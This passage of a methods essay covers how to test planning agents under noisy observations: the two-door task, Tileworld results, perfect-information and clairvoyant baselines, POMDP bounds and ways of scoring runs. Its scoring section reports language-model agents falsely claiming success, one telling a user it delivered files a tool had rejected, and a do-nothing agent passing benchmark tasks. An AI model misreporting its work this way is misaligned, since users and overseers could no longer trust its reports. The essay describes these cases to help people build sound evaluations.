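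An agent that trusts the sounds does much worse than one that knows how often they are wrong. If the sounds are wrong 70% of the time, the trusting agent succeeds in 30% of runs when it acts after one sound. Waiting until one door leads by two sounds lowers this to 16%, because further listening makes the agent more confident in the wrong door. An agent that knows the error rate and waits for the same lead succeeds in 84% of runs.

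A sweep from 0 to 70% wrong therefore tests both how well an agent copes with less information and whether it knows when to reverse the sounds. The sounds carry less and less information up to 50%, then more again beyond it. The success rate of an agent that knows to reverse them falls until 50% and then recovers, while that of an agent that trusts them keeps falling. The recovery doesn't contradict Blackwell, because no scrambling can turn a sound that is wrong 50% of the time into one that is wrong 70% of the time.

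Testing misinformation is reasonable if the agent may encounter a liar or a miswired sensor, but the experimenter should report those noise levels separately from the ones that test growing uncertainty. The sweep by Yao and colleagues, with mean belief errors of up to 0.7, also extends from uncertainty into misinformation.

### Repeated and one-sided errors

How much an agent gains by listening again depends on more than the accuracy of a single sound. Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that if one source is more informative than another, any number of independent observations from it are also more informative than the same number from the other. But real sensors' errors are often not independent. For example, a camera that misreads a label will probably misread it again in the same light.

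If an echo makes every sound in a run point to the same side, an agent that waits for a lead of two at q = 0.85 succeeds 85% of the time, compared with 97% when the sounds are independent, because the second sound only repeats the first. If each later sound instead has an even chance of copying the one before it and is otherwise independent, the agent succeeds 89% of the time. The sounds are right 85% of the time in all three cases, so reporting only the accuracy doesn't fully describe the noise level.

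Bias and scatter differ in a similar way. Two distance sensors can have the same root-mean-square error, a common summary of sensor quality, of 20 centimeters. One scatters its readings around the true value with a standard deviation of 20 centimeters, which averaging 25 independent readings reduces to 4 centimeters. The other shifts every reading by 20 centimeters in the same direction. Averaging does not reduce this shift, but an agent that knows about it can subtract it and recover the true distance.

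In the two-door task, a biased signal might be right 95% of the time when the prize is on the left and 75% of the time when it is on the right. Its average accuracy is still 85%, so an agent that acts after one sound still succeeds 85% of the time. A left sound raises the belief in "left" to 0.79 and a right sound lowers it to 0.06, compared with 0.85 and 0.15 for unbiased sounds. Neither range of beliefs contains the other, so by Blackwell's test neither signal is better for every purpose. An agent that wrongly assumes the sounds are unbiased, and waits until one side leads by two sounds, succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 97% when its assumption is right. As with entry points, it is clearer to vary the bias and the average accuracy one at a time, and to report the accuracy for each door.

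### Crossing noise with other factors

The ranking of agents in a sweep over noise levels can reverse when another setting changes. In a single game of the Tiger problem at an accuracy of 0.85, an agent that waits for a lead of three earns more than one that waits for a lead of two when the penalty for each sound is 1 (5.2 against 4.0), but less when the penalty is 2 (0.9 against 1.3). To find such reversals, the experimenter has to test every noise level with every listening penalty.

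Researchers have studied this kind of reversal for decades in Tileworld, a simulated grid Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. The rate of change acts as the noise level, because a plan can go out of date while the agent is carrying it out if the target hole vanishes or a nearer one appears.

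In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. Simari and Parsons report in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* that performance in this version depended on how fast the world changed, how much information the agent had, how likely its actions were to work, and how often it reconsidered its plan.

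A decade later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, crossed the world's rate of change with the time needed to make a plan. The world took between 1 and 80 steps for each step of the agent, and planning took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. The grid was 20 squares wide. A bold agent followed each plan to the end, while a cautious agent made a new plan before every action. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and measured effectiveness, the agent's score as a share of the highest possible score.

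When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan before every move. The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is surprising, because reconsidering couldn't hurt a perfect planner when planning takes no time. The lead probably reflects the agents' simple rule of heading for the nearest hole.

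Schut and Wooldridge also tested an adaptive agent that estimated when a new plan was worth making. When planning took no time, it beat both other agents at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. However, Schut and Wooldridge gave it an advantage by supplying statistics on how often holes appear and disappear, which may not be available outside a simulator.

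The choice of range can hide such differences. In an earlier study, *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment to a plan at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials in each of the 154 conditions. The most committed agent was more effective on average than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was statistically significant at all nine rates from 3 to 50 and clearest at 20, but not significant at either end point, 1 or 60.

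In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything, so their scores could differ only slightly. An experimenter who tested only these two extremes might have concluded that commitment doesn't matter.

Pollack's committed agent never fell behind, but the bold agent of Schut and Wooldridge did in fast worlds. The time needed for thinking may explain the difference. Deliberation used up time in Pollack's experiments, while the clear reversal in the later study came when planning took no time. The two versions of Tileworld also have different tasks and may measure the rate of change on different scales, so we can't compare the rates directly.

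The size of the task can also reverse a ranking. Simari and Parsons compared agents that keep a plan and decide when to reconsider it with agents that approximate the mathematically best policy. The approximating agents did better on a 7-by-7 grid and worse on a 20-by-20 grid. An exact solution has to cover every possible arrangement of holes, about a million states on a 4-by-4 grid and about 10¹⁶ on a 7-by-7 grid. The approximations reduce computation by ignoring most of the holes or most of the grid, which probably hurts performance more when the grid is large.

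Testing every combination of factors quickly increases the number of runs. Six noise levels, four planning times and three grid sizes make 72 conditions, or 7,200 runs at 100 runs each. The factors most worth crossing with noise are those that change what an agent can do about it, such as the number of times it may look or the time it needs to replan. A smaller design tests each of these factors at a low, a middle and a high setting and adds more settings only where the gap between agents changes. Pollack's results are a good reason to include the middle setting.

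## Choosing baselines

How good a result looks depends on the baseline. Suppose an agent in the two-door task may hear three sounds, each 75% accurate, and finds the prize in 75% of runs. An agent that knew where the prize was would find it every time, but the best possible use of three sounds succeeds only 84% of the time, so most of the tested agent's failures were unavoidable. An agent that opened the door indicated by the first sound would also succeed 75% of the time, so the tested agent gained nothing from the other two sounds.

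### Three meanings of "perfect information"

The usual perfect-information baseline is the same planner with access to the true current state. It measures how much this particular agent would gain from better information. The baseline keeps the planner's flaws, so a planner that goes around in circles may still do so when it knows the true state.

A more demanding baseline is an optimal planner that sees the true state at every step. When nothing is hidden, a POMDP becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), and the highest expected total reward from state s is

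V_MDP(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V_MDP(s′)],

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The most generous baseline is a clairvoyant, which also knows how every future chance event will turn out. This extra knowledge doesn't help in the two-door task, because the prize stays where it is and the chosen door always opens. It does help if the agent accidentally opens the door it didn't choose one time in ten. The table shows success rates at q = 0.75 with three sounds allowed.

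| Baseline | Steady hand | Slipping hand |
|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal planner with the true state | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Best use of three sounds | 0.84 | 0.775 |
| Acting on the first sound | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| No information | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The clairvoyant baseline knows in advance when its hand will slip, and on those runs it deliberately reaches for the wrong door so that the slip takes it to the right one. An agent that knows only where the prize is can't predict the slips, so it can't correct for them.

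Extra information can't lower the best achievable score, because an optimal agent could ignore it. The best score under noise is therefore no higher than an optimal planner's score with the true state, which is no higher than the clairvoyant's. The same-planner baseline can't exceed the optimal planner's score with the true state, but it may fall above or below the best score under noise.

In the slipping-hand example, better sounds, or more of them, would narrow the gap between 0.775 and 0.90. Nothing can close the gap between 0.90 and 1.00, because the slip hasn't happened yet when the agent chooses a door, so neither sensing nor planning can reveal it. Even a faultless agent will score lower than the clairvoyant whenever future chance events affect which action is best.

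### The value of information

Decision analysts measure what information is worth by comparing the payoff from acting with it and without it, an approach that Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, associates with Howard (1966). For a single decision with payoff U(a, s), the expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(a, s).

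In the first term the agent learns the state before choosing, while in the second it has to choose one action for all the states it considers possible. The EVPI in the two-door task is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 before any sound and 0.25 after one sound at q = 0.75. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes this quantity as an upper limit on what any investigation is worth. An agent that has heard one sound should therefore give up no more than a quarter of the prize's value for all further listening.

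The online textbook ArtInt also defines the value of a piece of information as the value of the best policy that can use it minus the value of the best policy that can't. By this definition, the first sound is worth 0.25 and a second sound on its own is worth nothing. If the second sound agrees with the first, the agent opens the same door as before, and if it disagrees, the agent has to guess. A second and third sound together are worth 0.09. An experimenter who allowed exactly two sounds could not distinguish the best agent from one that acts on the first sound, because both would score 75%.

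Both definitions assume that the agent makes the best use of what it knows, so an experiment with a real planner may give a different figure. The agent that acts on the first sound gains 25 points from learning the true state, while an agent that made the best use of three sounds would gain only 16.

### Upper bounds for larger tasks

In the two-door task, the best achievable score under noise is easy to calculate. For POMDPs in general, finding an optimal policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025, *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*). Researchers instead calculate upper bounds on the best score by assuming that the agent will see more than it really will.

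The simplest bound averages V_MDP over the agent's belief, as if the agent were about to learn the state and would see it from then on. A tighter one, QMDP, is usually credited to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, it assumes that all hidden information becomes visible after one step. The agent still has to choose its next action from its present belief:

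V_QMDP(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V_MDP(s′)].

The fast informed bound assumes the agent learns each state one step late. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that this bound is never above QMDP, which is never above the MDP bound. The table gives all three for the two-door task at q = 0.75, with no discount.

| Sounds allowed | Best achievable | Fast informed bound | QMDP | MDP |
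|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

QMDP is exact when the agent can't listen, but a single sound makes it useless because it assumes the sound will reveal where the prize is. The fast informed bound fails once there are two sounds. It assumes the agent will learn where the prize was one step earlier, and because the prize doesn't move, that is as good as learning where it is now.

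These bounds can be more informative when the state changes. Krale and colleagues describe a guessing game with two hidden states, in which the agent can guess for a reward of 1 or wait. Waiting provides no information, and the state switches with probability 0.2 each time the agent waits. Guessing immediately gives the best expected reward, 0.5. The QMDP bound is γ, and the fast informed bound is 0.8γ. Their own bound, which assumes the agent learns the state two steps late, is 0.68γ². At γ = 0.95, these are 0.95, 0.76 and 0.61.

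An upper bound can be higher than any score an agent can achieve. In the guessing game, QMDP assigns a value of γ to waiting and only 0.5 to guessing. A planner that acted on these values would wait forever and earn nothing, so its score would be a very poor estimate of what is achievable. Experimenters who report a "QMDP baseline" should say whether they mean the calculated bound or the planner's score.

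Hindsight optimization also comes in both forms. Kiesel and Ruml use it in *Planning Under Temporal Uncertainty Using Hindsight Optimization* to control a simulated office robot that may, for example, have to fetch keys from one of several possible places. The planner samples complete worlds from its belief, each with definite object locations, action outcomes and event times. For each action, it finds the best plan that could follow in each sampled world and averages the rewards. It then carries out the action with the highest average, updates its belief and repeats the process.

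If ω stands for one complete way that chance could turn out, including the hidden state, this method replaces the left side of the following inequality with the right:

max_π E[r(π, ω)] ≤ E[maxₐ r(a, ω)].

On the left, the agent has to choose one policy π before it knows ω, while on the right it chooses a separate action sequence a for each ω, as the clairvoyant does. The inequality holds because the best sequence for each world does at least as well there as π does.

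Kiesel and Ruml recommend the method as a simple baseline but acknowledge that its way of choosing actions is unsound. In a version of the two-door task with a useless "wait" action, for example, the planner is given the prize's location in every sampled world, so listening and waiting appear equally certain to lead to success. If it happens to wait until its turns run out, it succeeds half the time.

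### Charging the clairvoyant for its foresight

The clairvoyant's score can be far from anything achievable. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, calculate the clairvoyant's cost and the best achievable cost for a stock manager who orders goods over five periods without knowing the demand. The manager pays for each order, for unsold stock and for late deliveries. In one version, the best possible policy costs 607 on average, almost two and a half times the 248 paid by a clairvoyant that knows all future demand. When demand varied less around the same averages, the clairvoyant's cost rose from 41% to 84% of the best achievable cost. The gap therefore depends mainly on how unpredictable the task is, and is a poor measure of how good the manager is.

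*Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) describes two ways to tighten the bound. One is to give the imaginary agent less extra information. In a more complex version of the stock problem, where prices and average demand also change at random, a clairvoyant that knew everything in advance paid as little as 47% of the best achievable cost. An agent that knew future prices and average demand, but not the actual demand in each period, paid about 99%. Almost all of the clairvoyant's advantage came from knowing the actual demand.

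The other way is to let the agent see the future but charge it a penalty for using what it sees. The penalty may be any function p(a, ω) whose average is zero or less for every policy that uses only legitimate information. This gives the bound

E[r(π, ω)] ≤ E[maxₐ {r(a, ω) − p(a, ω)}].

The penalty doesn't lower the average score of an ordinary policy π. The clairvoyant could copy π, so the clairvoyant's average score after the penalty is still an upper bound on π's average score.

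The slipping-hand example shows how a penalty works. Suppose the agent knows where the prize is, and the penalty equals the reward it receives minus the reward it should have expected from the same choice. When the hand is about to slip, a clairvoyant that reaches for the wrong door receives 1 but should have expected 0.1, so the penalty is 0.9 and its net reward is 0.1. If it reaches for the right door, it receives 0 but should have expected 0.9, so the penalty is −0.9 and its net reward is 0.9. Reaching for the right door also gives a net reward of 0.9 when the hand doesn't slip. Foresight therefore no longer helps, and the bound falls from 1.00 to the achievable 0.90.

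Brown and colleagues prove that there is always a penalty that closes the gap completely. But calculating it requires the value of the best policy, which is unknown in any task where a bound is needed. Approximations can still work well. In the four five-period examples that Brown and Smith solved exactly, replacing each period's actual stock cost with its expected cost raised the bound to 98–100% of the best achievable cost.

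Comparing the agent's actions with the clairvoyant's can also expose the agent's faults. In an earlier inventory problem, Brown and colleagues saw that the clairvoyant cut its orders shortly before demand fell, while a simple short-sighted policy kept ordering too much. The timing of the fall was unpredictable, but the policy could have allowed for the possibility of one, and this suggested a better rule.

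### Baselines below the agent

An uncertainty-blind baseline treats its most likely belief as certain and replans when it observes something unexpected, as the planner FF-Replan does with the outcomes of actions. Its score depends on details the experimenter must specify. In the two-door task, it scores 75% if it hears one sound before choosing. If it chooses before hearing anything, both doors are equally likely and it scores 50%. Replanning can't help because the run ends when it opens a door. If it could try the other door after finding an empty room, it would always find the prize, and the task would no longer show whether an agent had handled uncertainty well.

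The no-information baseline needs similar care when some states are more common than others. Suppose the prize is on the left in 70% of runs. An agent that knows this and hears nothing opens the left door every time and scores 70%, while one that chooses at random scores 50%. Hearing a single sound at q = 0.75 raises the first agent's score only to 75%. Compared with the random agent's score, the sound would appear to add 25 points, although it adds only five. The no-information agent should therefore keep everything it would normally know before the run starts. One way to build it is to replace its observations with those from another, randomly chosen run, so that they look normal but carry no information about the present state.

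An agent can score lower than either of these baselines. If the two-door agent misreads left sounds as right sounds, it will do worse than guessing. An agent that scores below the no-information baseline is probably using its observations wrongly, since it would do better to ignore them.

### Splitting the loss

The best achievable score under noise, V*, divides the agent's loss into two parts:

V_true state − V_agent = (V_true state − V*) + (V* − V_agent).

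Here V_true state is the score of an optimal planner that sees the state. No agent with the same observations could avoid the first part of the loss. The second part comes from poor use of the evidence. The agent that acts on the first sound loses 25 points in total, of which about 16 were unavoidable and 9 came from poor use of the evidence. With the slipping hand, comparison with the clairvoyant adds a part for pure chance. The same agent then loses 30 points: 10 from unforeseeable slips, 12.5 from the limited information in the sounds and 7.5 from ignoring two of the sounds.

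The part of an agent's shortfall due to poor use of evidence doesn't show what the agent did wrong. An agent that stops listening after one sound scores 75%, and so does one that hears all three sounds but remembers only the last. Supplying the correct belief after each sound would raise the second agent's score to 84% but leave the first agent's at 75%.

In larger tasks, experimenters can usually only estimate a range for V*. Suppose the agent scores 0.70, a strong planner with the correct noise model scores 0.80, and a calculated upper bound on V* is 0.90. The optimal score with access to the true state is 1.00. V* must lie between 0.80 and 0.90, so between 0.10 and 0.20 of the agent's 0.30 shortfall was avoidable. An experimenter who treated the strong planner's score as the best achievable would conclude that only 0.10 was avoidable.

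Sometimes a good belief policy is available even when the state space is large. In a version of the game Battleship used by Tao and colleagues, the agent fires at a 10-by-10 grid and learns only whether each shot hit. An agent that could see the four ships could sink them in 14 shots without a miss, but an agent that can't see them should expect to need more. Tao and colleagues therefore set the ceiling at the average score of a program that plays optimally from its beliefs about where the ships are.

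### When perfect information is not an upper bound

The guarantee that information can't hurt applies to optimal agents. It often failed for the trained agents of Tao and colleagues, who introduced the POBAX test environments. In their experiment with walking bodies, they hid either the positions or the velocities of the joints. In each environment they compared a memoryless network given the partial observations, a memoryless network given the full state, and a recurrent network, which has a memory, given the partial observations. They trained all three with the same reinforcement-learning method. They first tried a range of learning settings on five random seeds, then trained each agent with its best settings in 30 new runs.

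The recurrent agent, which saw only part of the state, usually beat the memoryless agent that saw all of it. This happened, for example, on the Ant and Walker bodies when the recurrent agent saw only positions. The full state already included everything about the present that the recurrent agent could have reconstructed from memory, so better information can't explain its lead. The recurrent agents also had a different network and received their own previous action as an input. An experimenter who treated the full-state agent's performance as the upper limit might have concluded that the recurrent agent had fully compensated for the missing information, or even that hiding part of the state helped.

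In later comparisons on two of these tasks, velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah, Tao and colleagues also gave the full-state agent a recurrent network, because the agent performed better with one. It then outperformed every agent that had to rely on memory. This fits the explanation that the network had made the difference, but it isn't independent proof, because they had selected these tasks for being "memory improvable", meaning that agents do better on them with more state information.

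A perfect-information baseline should therefore change only the information the agent receives. T-Maze, another POBAX task, comes close. A signal at the start shows whether the reward will be up or down at the end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember it. In the full-information version, the signal stays on throughout. Both versions use the same four input numbers in the same format, so the experimenter can train an identical network on each.

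The full state often needs a larger input, so a trained network has to change to accept it. The experimenter can still keep the same type of network, approximate size, amount of training and tuning effort. These factors can affect performance. For example, Tao and colleagues found that wider networks did consistently better on velocity-only Walker, with diminishing gains. For a language-model agent, the experimenter can use the same prompt in both conditions and change only the stated probability, say from 0.75 to 1.

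With trained agents, the experimenter also has to decide whether to supply the true state during training or only in the test. An agent trained on noisy observations may not have learned to rely on accurate ones, so when given the true state it could score well below what it would achieve after retraining. The experimenter can test without retraining to find out how much better sensors would help the existing agent, or retrain to find out what the method could achieve without noise.

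As in the Tiger problem, better information can lower an optimal agent's success rate if the agent maximizes something other than success rate. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 2 points for the trip if a bridge is open or 14 if it is closed, with equal chances. A robot that doesn't know whether the bridge is open expects to lose 8 points on the trip, so it makes every delivery and gains 2 points on average. A robot that knows stays at home when the bridge is closed. It gains 4 points on average but delivers only half the parcels, so it would look worse in a comparison of delivery rates.

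An experimenter may call an agent "fully observable" even though it can't observe the full state. In POBAX's RockSample task, the best-informed agent received only the latest noisy sensor reading for each rock. An agent that knew every rock's true quality would presumably have done better, so the gap between the best-informed agent and the others understates how much missing information reduces performance.

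### Competitors with better information

Comparisons between agents are hard to interpret when the agents have different information. In the scheduling experiment by Yao and colleagues, the rival schedulers had true beliefs while the scheduler under test had uncertain ones. A win despite this disadvantage is good evidence for the agent's planner, provided that other conditions were equal, but a loss could be due to either the planner or the information.

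Suppose the agent under test makes the best use of three sounds that are each 75% accurate (q = 0.75), while its competitor acts on the first sound but hears perfectly. The competitor succeeds more often, 100% to 84%, although it is the worse planner. When both hear the 75% accurate sounds, the agent under test succeeds more often, 84% to 75%. The safest design runs every agent under every information condition, so that readers can compare planners with equal information and see how much each one gains from perfect information.

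If a new method's main contribution is a better way to update beliefs, every agent should receive the same raw observations and the same facts about the noise, and form its own beliefs from them. Giving every agent the same beliefs would remove the advantage that the experiment is meant to measure.

The agents being compared also need the same number of observations. At q = 0.75, an agent that may hear five sounds can reach 90%, compared with 84% for one that may hear three, without planning any better. If agents choose how often to listen, the experimenter can set the same maximum for all of them and report how many sounds each one used.

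## Scoring the runs and deciding how many to make

A run succeeds if the goal holds in the world when the run ends. The agent's own belief about the goal is a poor measure of success, especially when its noise model is wrong. The two-door agent that overestimates the accuracy of the sounds is as confident when it opens the wrong door as when it opens the right one, so scoring its runs by its belief would show almost no effect of noise.

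### Checking the world, not the report

Language-model agents usually end a run by stating whether they succeeded, but they can be wrong. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control a robot by writing code, calls a false claim of success an overclaim and a false claim of failure an underclaim. A separate program checked whether each attempt succeeded. The table shows the success claims of three agents, with 75 attempts each.

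| Agent | Successes it reported as successes | Failures it reported as successes | Share of its success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 54 of 55 | 3 of 20 | 5% |
| Opus Reference | 36 of 37 | 13 of 38 | 27% |
| Opus Claude Code | 30 of 34 | 11 of 41 | 27% |

For both Opus agents, 27% of success claims were false, but Opus Reference overclaimed after 34% of its failures, compared with 27% for the other agent. The choice of denominator matters even more in a noise sweep. Suppose an agent reports all its successes and overclaims after 30% of its failures. When it succeeds in 90% of runs, 3% of its success claims are false. When noise lowers its success rate to 50%, 23% are false, even though its reporting habits haven't changed. The overclaim rate among failures is therefore the better measure of reporting. This rate can be very high. In *RUIBench* (2026), another robot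 test, Claude Code and Codex claimed completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed episodes.

Some benchmarks combine the outcome and the report in one score. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores for agents in simulated houses. One requires only that the goal holds at the end, and the other also requires a correct final report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but scored 37.1% and 17.4% when a correct report was also required. InternVL3.5-38B often reached the goal and then used up its remaining steps without reporting, so the combined score alone could wrongly suggest that Doubao-Seed-1.8 was twice as good at acting under uncertainty.

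If the simulator exposes the true state, a program should check that state to score each run. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) instead had five language models judge transcripts of customer-service agents. The best setup gave a false success a higher suspicion score than a true one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and an agent with a badly wrong belief is likely to write such messages.

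A program can also check the wrong thing. In some airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent should refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. If noise made an agent give up, its score on those tasks would fall only to 38%, so a do-nothing agent is worth including in every sweep.

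Scoring only the final state can miss false statements made along the way. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool rejected an agent's attempt to deliver some audio clips. One agent admitted this, while the other told the user that it had delivered them. Both later completed the delivery by another route and received the same full reward. The reward correctly measured goal achievement, so honesty needs a separate score.

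### Several goals, harm and refusal

When a run has several goals, the average number achieved may not show how often the agent achieves all of them. An agent that achieves each of ten goals with probability 0.9, independently, averages nine goals but achieves all ten in only 35% of runs. Another agent might also average nine by achieving all ten in 90% of runs and none in the rest. The average is the natural measure if each goal has value by itself, as with ten separate deliveries, but the share of runs that achieve every goal is more informative if the goals are parts of one job.

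Partial credit for intermediate steps has a similar problem. A robot that always picks up the parcel and reaches the right building but never hands the parcel over would score 67% on a three-step task. Partial credit is still useful for finding where noise interrupts a plan, if the experimenter reports it alongside the goal-achievement rate.

Failures also differ in the damage they do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Their safety score is

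1 − Pr(violation) × average severity of a violation.

They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because an average could hide rare catastrophes. But the score can hide them too, since an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs gets 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs. Reporting the number of violations at each severity avoids this. The count should include successful runs, since an agent may reach its goal by breaking a rule. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27–78% of the successes reported on τ-bench.

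Sometimes the right decision is not to act. Suppose the two-door agent may leave both doors shut, and opening the wrong one carries a penalty of c times the value of the prize. If the agent believes with probability p that the prize is behind a door, opening that door has an expected payoff of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With c = 4, the threshold is 0.8, so the agent should open the door after one sound at q = 0.85 but decline after one sound at q = 0.75. As accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.75, a faultless agent's success rate falls from 85% to zero, while an agent that always opens a door still succeeds 75% of the time. However, the second agent's average payoff falls from 0.25 to −0.25.

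*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) would count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or asks a person. That rewards good judgment, but it combines runs in which the agent achieved the goal with runs in which it didn't. Reporting the shares of runs in which the agent achieved the goal, declined or failed keeps them apart. The experimenter can then judge each refusal by comparing the belief that the evidence supported with the threshold. It doesn't matter whether the door would have been the right one, because the agent couldn't know that.

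### The price of uncertainty

An agent that is free to gather evidence can keep its success rate high by gathering more before it acts. Two formulas describe the trade-off between success rate and the amount of evidence gathered in the two-door task, for an agent that waits until it has heard k more sounds from one side than from the other.

A sequence of sounds that ends with the correct side k ahead contains some number m of wrong sounds and m + k right ones, so its probability is qᵐ⁺ᵏ(1 − q)ᵐ. Swapping the right and wrong sounds gives a sequence that ends with the wrong side k ahead, with probability qᵐ(1 − q)ᵐ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (q ÷ (1 − q))ᵏ times the second for every value of m. The chance of stopping on the correct side, P, is therefore also (q ÷ (1 − q))ᵏ times the chance of stopping on the wrong side, 1 − P. Solving for P gives P = qᵏ ÷ (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ).

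For the number of sounds, follow the lead of the correct side. Each sound raises it by 1 with probability q and lowers it by 1 otherwise, an average change of 2q − 1. At the end the lead is k with probability P and −k with probability 1 − P, so its average is k(2P − 1). The average total change equals the average change per sound times the average number of sounds, which gives

average sounds = k(2P − 1) ÷ (2q − 1).

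At q = 0.5 the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the average is k². The table uses the smallest lead that makes the agent at least 95% sure. The fifth column subtracts one hundredth of the prize's value for each sound, and the last column gives the best success rate with only three sounds.

| Accuracy q | Lead k | Success, free to listen | Average sounds | Success minus 0.01 per sound | Success, three sounds |
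|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 95% | 1 | 0.94 | 99% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 97% | 2.7 | 0.94 | 94% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 96% | 5.6 | 0.91 | 84% |
| 0.65 | 5 | 96% | 15.2 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 0.55 | 15 | 95% | 136 | −0.41 | 57% |

At q = 0.55, the agent that is free to listen still succeeds 95% of the time, but it spends more on listening than the prize is worth. An agent that took the cost into account would stop at a lead of two and earn 0.56 on average. With a limit of three sounds, the same noise sharply lowers the success rate. Both results are correct, but a success rate means little unless the experimenter also reports how much evidence the agent was allowed to gather and how much it used.

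Time limits need the same care because the success rate depends on how the experimenter treats unfinished runs. At q = 0.65, stopping every run after 15 sounds leaves about a third unfinished. Counting those as failures gives a success rate of 63%, while letting the agent open the door it currently favors when time runs out gives 89%. A drop in success under noise may therefore come from the rule for unfinished runs.

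Two agents can also have the same success rate while using different amounts of resources. At q = 0.75, an agent that always listens three times succeeds 84% of the time. An agent that stops as soon as two sounds agree succeeds just as often but listens 2.4 times on average. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found much larger differences in cost among programs that solved coding problems with the language models of the time. A simple method that retried after a failed test was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent they tested, and one elaborate agent cost over 50 times as much as the simple method. They recommend plotting accuracy against cost to show whether any agent is both cheaper and more accurate than another. In a noise sweep, the experimenter can draw one such plot for each noise level.

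### Summarizing a curve in one number

Researchers often reduce a noise curve, which shows how an agent's success rate changes as the share of wrong observations rises, to a single number. The table shows the success rates for three invented agents, followed by five possible summaries of each curve.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% wrong | 90, 88, 84, 78, 70% | 50, 48, 45, 40, 35% | 90, 72, 71, 71, 70% |
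| Absolute drop | 20 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| Retained share | 78% | 70% | 78% |
| Fitted slope, per 10 points of noise | −5.0 points | −3.8 points | −4.1 points |
| Area under the curve, as an average | 82.5% | 43.9% | 73.5% |
| Noise level at which success falls below 75% | 34% | already below | 8% |

B is more robust than A when measured by absolute drop, because it loses 15 points and A loses 20, but it is less robust when measured by retained share, because it keeps 70% of its successes and A keeps 78%. The absolute drop is useful for knowing how many extra failures noise will cause. The retained share describes the proportional loss, which makes agents with different starting points easier to compare.

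Both measures treat A and C as equal, since they use only the end points. But C loses nearly all of its 20 points at the lowest noise level, which would matter a great deal to someone whose sensors are wrong 10% of the time. The slope is even more misleading, because it makes C look more robust than A. The area under the curve separates them, but it depends on the range and spacing of the noise levels, and it mixes robustness with general ability, so B does badly on it. The noise level at which success falls below a chosen threshold is directly useful in practice, if there is a good reason for the threshold.

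The retained share needs an adjustment when guessing often works. In the two-door task, an agent whose success rate falls from 100% to 50% retains half its successes but does no better than chance. Subtracting the no-information baseline from both rates gives a retained share of zero.

A ratio is also unreliable when the agent rarely succeeds even with perfect information. If it succeeds in 10 of 100 runs without noise and in 8 of 100 other runs with noise, the retained share is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 194%. Rabanser and colleagues cap their version of the ratio at 1, which keeps scores between 0 and 1 but biases them downward. If noise has no effect and sampling error makes the ratio 0.95 half the time and 1.05 the other half, the capped values average 0.975 instead of 1.

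### Repeating the same task

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. One agent might always solve half of the tasks and never the others, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed 50% of the time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two measures that separate them. If an agent succeeds in c of m runs on a task, then for that task

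pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second the chance that all of them do. The experimenter averages each over the tasks. For the agent that always solves half the tasks, both are 50% at k = 5. For the agent with an even chance on every task, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%.

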